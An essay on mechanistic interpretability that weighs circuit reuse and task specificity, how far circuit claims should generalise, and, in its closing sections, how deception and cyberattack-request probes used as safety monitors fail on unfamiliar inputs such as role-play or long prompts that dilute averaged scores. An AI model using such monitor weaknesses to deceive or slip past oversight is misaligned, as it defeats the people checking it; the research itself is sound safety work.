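Circuits for different tasks often share parts. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects. This suggested that the network solves both tasks with much the same algorithm. But two tasks may also share parts because every task needs them, and comparing two circuits can't show which explanation is right.

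Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tried to separate them in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They tested five language models from three companies, with up to 4 billion parameters, on addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of the model's parts that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

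They then measured two things. Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares the harm from removing a task's own circuit with the harm from removing the others:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average fall without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits reduced it by an average of 59, the gap would be 1 point. The researchers ran the whole analysis twice, once with a refined version of edge attribution patching and once with a newer method called relevance patching, which uses different rules to trace importance backwards through the network.

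| Parts | Discovery method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Edge attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | Edge attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but hardly any of the same neurons recur across examples. In one model, Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers hoped would be better units, and found that they behaved much like neurons.

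The two discovery methods found surprisingly different circuits for the same task in the same model, with an average overlap of 0.23 in heads and blocks. Edge attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. So a circuit's contents may depend more on the method used to find it than on the task it is for. At least one of the methods must be missing parts that matter or including parts that don't, unless the network has many interchangeable routes, as the copying study suggests.

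Some of the high reuse and low specificity follows from the size of the parts. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of these parts has about 23, and the circuits that edge attribution patching found in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks. Circuits built from such large parts therefore had little chance of being specific, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

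The gap could also be near zero if removing any of the six circuits crippled the network, because that damage would hide the effect of a small part specific to one task. Li and Subramani therefore learned more by separating the parts that two tasks shared from the parts that only one of them used. For this test, they included only heads and blocks that appeared in the circuit of every example. Removing the shared parts usually did the most damage, and removing the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as the task that used them.

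Addition was the exception among the six tasks. Removing the parts exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. Those parts were also involved in every addition example. So heads and blocks can be both consistent across a task's examples and fairly specific to that task, although they weren't for the other five tasks.

The neuron circuit for indirect objects was also an exception, because removing it left accuracy on that task unchanged. These circuits contain only neurons from MLP blocks, but attention heads perform much of the computation for indirect objects, at least in GPT-2 small, so the search may have missed the components that mattered.

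### Breadth and specificity

Two kinds of breadth are at issue here. A part can matter for many inputs within one task, or it can matter for many tasks. Three invented parts of a network show the difference:

| Part | Share of addition problems that need it | Fall in accuracy on addition without it | Average fall on other tasks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 90 points | 88 points |
| Y | 95% | 80 points | 3 points |
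| Z | 1% | 1 point | 0 points |

X is the broadest, since it matters for everything, but that makes it a poor explanation of how the network adds. The same explanation would work for science questions. Z is perfectly specific but applies to only one problem in a hundred. People who ask for the circuit for addition usually want Y.

If a unit must also hold for other tasks, the projection requirement favours X over Y. Supporters of the requirement can avoid this by testing for breadth only across inputs that require the same computation. X passes that test as easily as Y does, so they would also need a separate test of specificity. Defenders of the task-relative view need one too. X is relevant to addition by any standard based on removing parts, so relevance alone doesn't show that a part explains anything about addition in particular.

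The shared blocks that Li and Subramani found respond to whatever each task depends on, such as the numbers in a sum or the order of the names. Both of their discovery methods multiply a part's estimated influence on the answer by how much its activity differs between an original and an altered prompt, so a part whose activity stayed the same would score zero. The shared blocks therefore aren't quite like the swimming rat's liver, whose activity hardly depends on the search.

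One explanation is that a single MLP block does different jobs for different tasks. A block contains thousands of neurons, and networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so the same block may matter to two tasks for unrelated reasons. If so, specificity is low because researchers chose too large a unit. The neuron results support this explanation, though neurons have the opposite problem of seldom recurring.

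Another possibility is that tasks differ mainly in how their parts are connected. Li and Subramani compared lists of parts, so two tasks could use the same heads and blocks but send different signals between them. Franco and colleagues found something like this even within one task, where the same name mover in GPT-2 small receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. The result about low specificity therefore applies to parts and leaves open whether whole circuits, including their connections, are specific to their tasks.

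Li and Subramani suggest that networks may generalise partly because they reuse the same operations in new settings. One example is induction heads, which also take part in the indirect object circuit. In the copying study, heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word they should copy were especially common in the core shared by all five conditions.

An induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a word. Researchers can use this description to make a different prediction for every prompt, including prompts from tasks that nobody has studied, whereas someone who measured only the harm from removing these heads might rank them with X. Researchers don't yet have such a description for most of the shared MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 parts that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Three were attention heads, one of which attended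 mostly to the start of the text. The other 14 were MLP blocks, which they left for later work.

Removing parts therefore measures only one kind of specificity, which is whether the damage is confined to a task. It doesn't measure whether an account of the part makes precise predictions. Removing an induction head damages more than one task, yet the account of what the head does makes precise predictions. "Block 7 is needed for addition" could be true of a block whose removal damages only addition, and we still couldn't use it to predict which sums the network will get wrong.

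The first measure matters most to people who want to change a network rather than understand it. Someone who edits a shared block to correct the model's arithmetic may also worsen its answers to science questions, however well they understand what the block does. Li and Subramani suggest that methods that adjust only a particular direction in the network's activity, leaving the rest of the block unchanged, may be less likely to cause such damage.

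## Stating the scope of a mechanism

An engineer who edits a block to correct a model's arithmetic needs to know what else the block does, but a researcher explaining one wrong sum may not. Neither extreme in the dispute over circuits allows for this difference, because a circuit's failure outside its task never counts against it on the task-relative view and always counts against it under the projection requirement.

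Researchers could also take a position in between. They could state the scope of every claim and test the claim near the limits of that scope. They could expect a circuit's parts to generalize without expecting the same of the whole circuit. Or they could decide how far a claim must generalize based on its intended use.

### Claims with stated limits

The scope of a claim is the range of inputs, tasks or networks for which researchers assert it. If researchers had to state the scope of every claim, even a circuit traced on a single prompt would be acceptable, as long as nobody claimed it covered more. The rule would exclude claims that go beyond their evidence, as when researchers test 15 templates and announce "the circuit for identifying indirect objects".

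Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives a reason to accept explanations that have limits. On this account, a generalisation explains something if it is invariant, which means that it would continue to hold if someone intervened to change the things it relates. The range of changes it survives is its domain of invariance, and that range can be small. Woodward's example is a spring that obeys a version of Hooke's law:

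force = −K × extension

If a spring's stiffness K is 50 newtons per metre, it pulls back with a force of 1 newton when stretched by 2 centimetres, and 2 newtons when stretched by 4 centimetres. The rule fails if someone overstretches, heats or cuts the spring. It still explains the force at 2 centimetres, because we can use it to work out what the force would have been at other small extensions.

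A useful test of a claim's stability changes the things that the claim relates. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, that stays true wherever Mars is. But putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin is a dime. In the indirect object templates, replacing a store with a garden is like moving Mars, because the three-step algorithm is about which names repeat. A researcher looking for the algorithm's limits should therefore change how often each name occurs.

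Woodward uses "scope" more narrowly, to mean how many systems a generalisation fits, and argues that scope in this sense has little to do with how well the generalisation explains. If only one spring in the universe obeyed Hooke's law, the law could still hold over a wide range of extensions and explain that spring's behaviour. By the same reasoning, a circuit that exists only in GPT-2 small can explain what GPT-2 small does. Failure on new sentences is more serious than absence from other networks, because an account that fails when the same network is given a different sentence answers fewer questions about what that network would have done.

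Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, complain that researchers often report results on carefully chosen examples or a narrow distribution, and leave out the failures. One test they propose looks at close neighbours of a prompt. Researchers write several paraphrases, intervene on the same part each time, and compare the effects:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects / average squared effect)

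If ablating a head lowers the score by 2 on each of two paraphrases, consistency is 1. If it lowers the score by 3 on one and 1 on the other, consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it lowers one score by 2 and raises the other by 2, consistency is 0. A low value is a sign that the claim is worded too broadly.

### Retreating after every failure

The obvious objection is that researchers can narrow a scope whenever it becomes inconvenient. Suppose they claim that the indirect object circuit covers sentences about giving, but it fails when the gift is a kiss or a necklace, so they exclude those sentences. If they keep excluding failures, they end up claiming only that the circuit works on the sentences where it works, which is trivially true.

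One reply is that a scope has to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers fix it before they run the test.
2. They describe it without mentioning whether the circuit succeeds.
3. They can explain, from how the mechanism works, why it stops there.

The scope of a claim about a circuit should be fixed in advance, described without reference to whether the circuit matches the network, and accompanied by an explanation of why the circuit fails outside it. Without the second requirement, someone could announce beforehand that the claim covers "all sentences on which the circuit matches the network". An arbitrary list of a thousand sentences could meet the first two requirements but not the third. For example, the original circuit leaves out the duplicate token heads at the second "Mary", which explains why it stops matching the network when both names repeat. Nobody has a comparable explanation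 for the failures on kisses and necklaces, so excluding romantic objects would be ad hoc.

But if researchers had to explain every limit of a claim before making it, they would lose a lot of good science. Woodward points out that physicists used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to explain things long before they knew that the equations break down at scales where quantum effects matter. Biologists likewise rely on Mendel's law of segregation, by which each gene of a pair has an even chance of passing into an egg or sperm cell. They had to check to learn that one gene variant in house mice violates this law, because the exception can't be derived from the law itself. Researchers can use a generalisation without knowing exactly where it stops holding, as long as they know that it covers the case at hand.

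It therefore seems reasonable to require that any claim's scope be fixed in advance and described independently. Researchers can explain the limit later, but until they do, they have less reason to trust the claim on untested inputs within its scope.

Woodward also shows why adding an exception to a claim is rarely progress. Physicists expect general relativity to fail below the Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Restricting the equations to distances above the Planck length might remove every exception, but it would not describe what happens at smaller distances. Adding "unless the right name repeats" to the indirect object claim is no more informative. Nainani and colleagues made progress by finding the extra connections that the network uses in sentences where that name repeats.

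### Where generalisation enters a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to put a price on exceptions. They borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and give each explanation a score:

score = log(probability of the observations, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises this score. Suppose an exception for kisses adds 30 bits to the description and makes the observed results about 1,000 times more probable, a gain of 10 bits. The score falls by 20, so the exception isn't worth making. If a single exception accounted for enough failures to gain 50 bits, the score would rise by 20, and researchers would have some reason to think they had found a real boundary. The method is weak because it depends on a measure of complexity,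 and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers have yet to settle on one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count being hard to vary as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They treat validity separately. To be valid, a mechanistic explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. It doesn't have to succeed on unfamiliar inputs.

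Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat generalisation as a virtue of explanations, which they call fruitfulness. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the observations used to build it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later observations, whether from the same distribution or a different one. They consider fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They rate research on circuits poorly for unification, because researchers mostly study single circuits and give little attention to how circuits for related tasks share parts.

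The argument in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's (2025) companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has the same structure. They define an explanation as faithful over some distribution of data if the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activity on that data, so a claim of faithfulness applies only to a particular distribution. But they also hold that the aim is to explain how a network generalises. On their account, a circuit can be valid and faithful on 15 templates and still be a worse explanation than a rival that also covers other sentences. This supports a preference for projection, but not the view that a circuit without it is unreal.

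### The indirect object claim in three sizes

The prompts in which "Mary" occurs two or three times show how much the scope of the claim matters. The table gives three versions of the claim.

| Scope | Claim | Effect of the prompts that repeat "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | On the 15 templates, GPT-2 small finds the right name mainly through 26 heads, each at certain positions | None, because these prompts don't fit the templates |
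| Middling | In English sentences where one of two named people gives the other something, GPT-2 small finds the right name mainly through these heads, by removing repeated names | They support the part about the heads and refute the part about removing names |
| Wide | Language models find indirect objects by removing every repeated name | They refute it, because GPT-2 small is a language model and does something else |

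These prompts don't count against the narrow claim, but other evidence can. For example, the circuit prefers "Rachel" after "Rachel gave a kiss to", which is a failure inside the templates. Because the claim includes the word "mainly", a few such failures don't refute it. They would refute the stronger claim that the circuit matches the network on every prompt of this kind.

Researchers learn most from the middle claim, because the new prompts support one part of it and contradict another. The network still uses all 26 heads, but the algorithm no longer describes its behaviour. Researchers could revise the claim to say that the duplicate token heads mark every repeated name, but they would then have to explain why the network still usually favours "Mary".

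One could also repair the wide claim by dropping the algorithm and saying only that language models contain heads that copy names. The prompts that repeat "Mary" provide no evidence for or against this weaker claim, because Nainani and colleagues ran them on a single network.

### Reasoning about inputs nobody has tested

The middling claim covers far more sentences than anyone could test, so accepting it means extrapolating. Biologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. Rats are a good guide only if the relevant mechanism is similar in people. But if biologists already knew the human mechanism well enough to check that, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a book Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

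Steel proposes comparing only the stages at which the two mechanisms are likely to differ in ways that matter. This method, comparative process tracing, favours late stages because earlier differences should show up there too. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. The body processes these poisons in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second only mice make the poison harmless very effectively. Biologists could therefore conclude that rats are the better guide to humans without following the whole process in a person.

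The method can work even when there are some differences. Less of the poison bound to DNA in the rats than in human cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish, while the rat cells were in living animals.

The circle is less of a problem for neural networks, because a researcher can easily run the network on any given sentence. But nobody can run it on every sentence, and searching for a new circuit for each kind of sentence is slow. Steel's advice could save some of that work. When "Mary" repeats, the stage most likely to differ is the detection of repeated names, so a researcher could run the network on a few such sentences and record where the S-inhibition heads attend. One of these heads divides its attention about equally between the two names, which suggests that the original account won't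 hold unchanged.

Comparing only the late stages of a mechanism is riskier in a network than in a liver. The name mover head that Franco and colleagues studied copies the right name in both name orders, although it receives very different signals in each. Someone who checked only that head would conclude that the whole mechanism was the same. Backup heads can also hide an earlier difference.

Khosrowi (2021) observes in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that even when the method works, it yields only qualitative claims, such as that one thing affects another in both populations. Estimating the size of the effect takes stronger assumptions. A few attention patterns might justify expecting the same heads to matter in a new kind of sentence, but not expecting a faithfulness of 0.8.

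### Expecting only the parts to project

Glennan's early requirement is another middle position, because only a mechanism's parts, not the whole, must work elsewhere. The duplicate token heads and induction heads, which passed their tests on random tokens, meet this requirement, but the patchwork in the adding network does not.

There is some evidence that simple parts recur across networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The location of the heads varied much more. So a claim about such heads could have a wide scope if it concerns when they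 form, but not if it concerns which layer they occupy. Trott distinguishes several ways in which parts of two networks may correspond, including function, position, time of development and relations to other parts. A claim that covers several networks should specify which it is about. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which is not enough to establish what they do.

Some parts of a network, such as a head that affects only the name movers, may have no role apart from their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Glennan's requirement that parts behave predictably elsewhere may be too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Such behaviour is good evidence that researchers have divided a network sensibly, but requiring it of every part would exclude some real mechanisms.

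Knowing how the parts behave also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction about the whole. For example, the three-step summary fails on prompts with two "Marys".

### When a use demands projection

How much projection to ask for may depend on what someone wants to do. According to Woodward, economists accept that brain surgery could make a selfish person generous and so break their generalisations about choice, but they object if a generalisation fails when prices or information change. Economic policies change those things. Similarly, a circuit for one prompt can be enough for someone who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer, but not for a company that wants to monitor a model's users.

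Many such monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The network computes this activity anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Unlike a circuit, a probe can detect something without showing how the network produces it. But it has to work on inputs that nobody has chosen in advance, so using it as a monitor requires projection.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception using the usual measure, AUROC. This is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the highest score on two unfamiliar datasets combined was 0.722.

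That combined figure covers two unfamiliar datasets with very different results. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one, but none exceeded 0.706 on the other, which involves role-play. This may be because the honest and deceptive examples in the training data and the easier dataset contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions before them, whereas in the role-play dataset the answers themselves differ. Stating the scope as "deception signalled by the instructions" rather than "deceptive text" would have made this boundary visible. Model size may also matter, since another group's probe scored 0.964 on the role-play data with a much larger model.

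Google DeepMind met a different boundary when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One cause is easy to see in a probe that averages a score over all tokens. Suppose that ten harmful tokens score 4 each and all the others score 0:

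average in a prompt of 40 tokens = 40 / 40 = 1

average in a prompt of 4,000 tokens = 40 / 4,000 = 0.01

A probe with a threshold of 0.5 catches the short prompt and misses the long one. If the probe uses the highest score instead of the average, it gets 4 both times. Kramár and colleagues designed probes along these lines that did better on long inputs. Researchers could explain the failure on long prompts from how the monitor works, and that explanation led to a partial fix. Broad generalisation also required varied training data, and multi-turn conversations and attempts to trick the model remained difficult.

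Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data. Probes trained on text in several styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not included in training. For circuits, this means that a network may still carry the information a monitor was supposed to read, even when the monitor fails on new inputs.

Other results are mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one set of mathematics problems to another without changing the model. Standard probes scored 63.0 out of 100, and probes that compare activity with a set of reference examples scored 75.3. On a task about harmful content, using reference examples made almost no difference. *Legible Failures* (2026) had more success with a probe that detects when a model mixes up which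 details in a prompt belong together. When prompts had new vocabulary, new distracting text or new amounts of interference, the probe was still a better guide to errors than the model's own confidence in all six models tested, without retraining. Combining two of these changes removed the advantage in one model.

A builder who can describe the inputs a monitor will receive can write training examples to match, but the number needed to cover those inputs varies. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut such a training set from 590 examples to 80. Probes for harmful requests lost a few hundredths of AUROC, while probes for instructions lost up to 0.21.

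Letting the use set the standard is difficult because people often can't foresee the use. An attacker looks for inputs outside the range the monitor's builder had in mind, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The builder can learn from a stated scope which inputs the monitor has passed its tests on, but stating the scope can't confine the monitor to those inputs.

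### Unreal mechanisms and unfit ones

We judge whether a mechanism exists by evidence from inside the claim's scope, so the answer doesn't vary from one user to another. Whether the mechanism is good enough for a job depends on the use, which can also set how far the claim must extend. A mechanism can therefore exist but be inadequate for a particular job, and a proposed mechanism can be good enough for a job even if the evidence shows that it doesn't exist.

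The narrow indirect object circuit is real, but its uses are limited. Its heads account for most of GPT-2 small's performance on the templates, but the circuit isn't a reliable guide to how confident the model will be on other sentences. The maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks, by contrast, didn't identify even a narrow mechanism for the task. They matched an algorithm perfectly, but the networks couldn't do the task, so there was no mechanism for it to find.

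Something can also be useful without being the mechanism. In another of Woodward's examples, a falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but holding the needle in place doesn't prevent the storm. Similarly, a deception probe may respond to something that usually accompanies deception. It can then be a useful alarm for as long as the two occur together, but altering what it responds to wouldn't make the model honest.

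When a circuit or a probe fails on new inputs, researchers can therefore check whether the claim still holds inside its original scope, using other ablations and prompts they haven't tried. Separately, they can study what the network does on the new inputs, as Nainani and colleagues did. A company choosing a monitor may not need either check. If a deception probe scores 0.706 on role-play and the company's users mostly role-play, the company can reject the probe without settling whether the model has a mechanism for deception.
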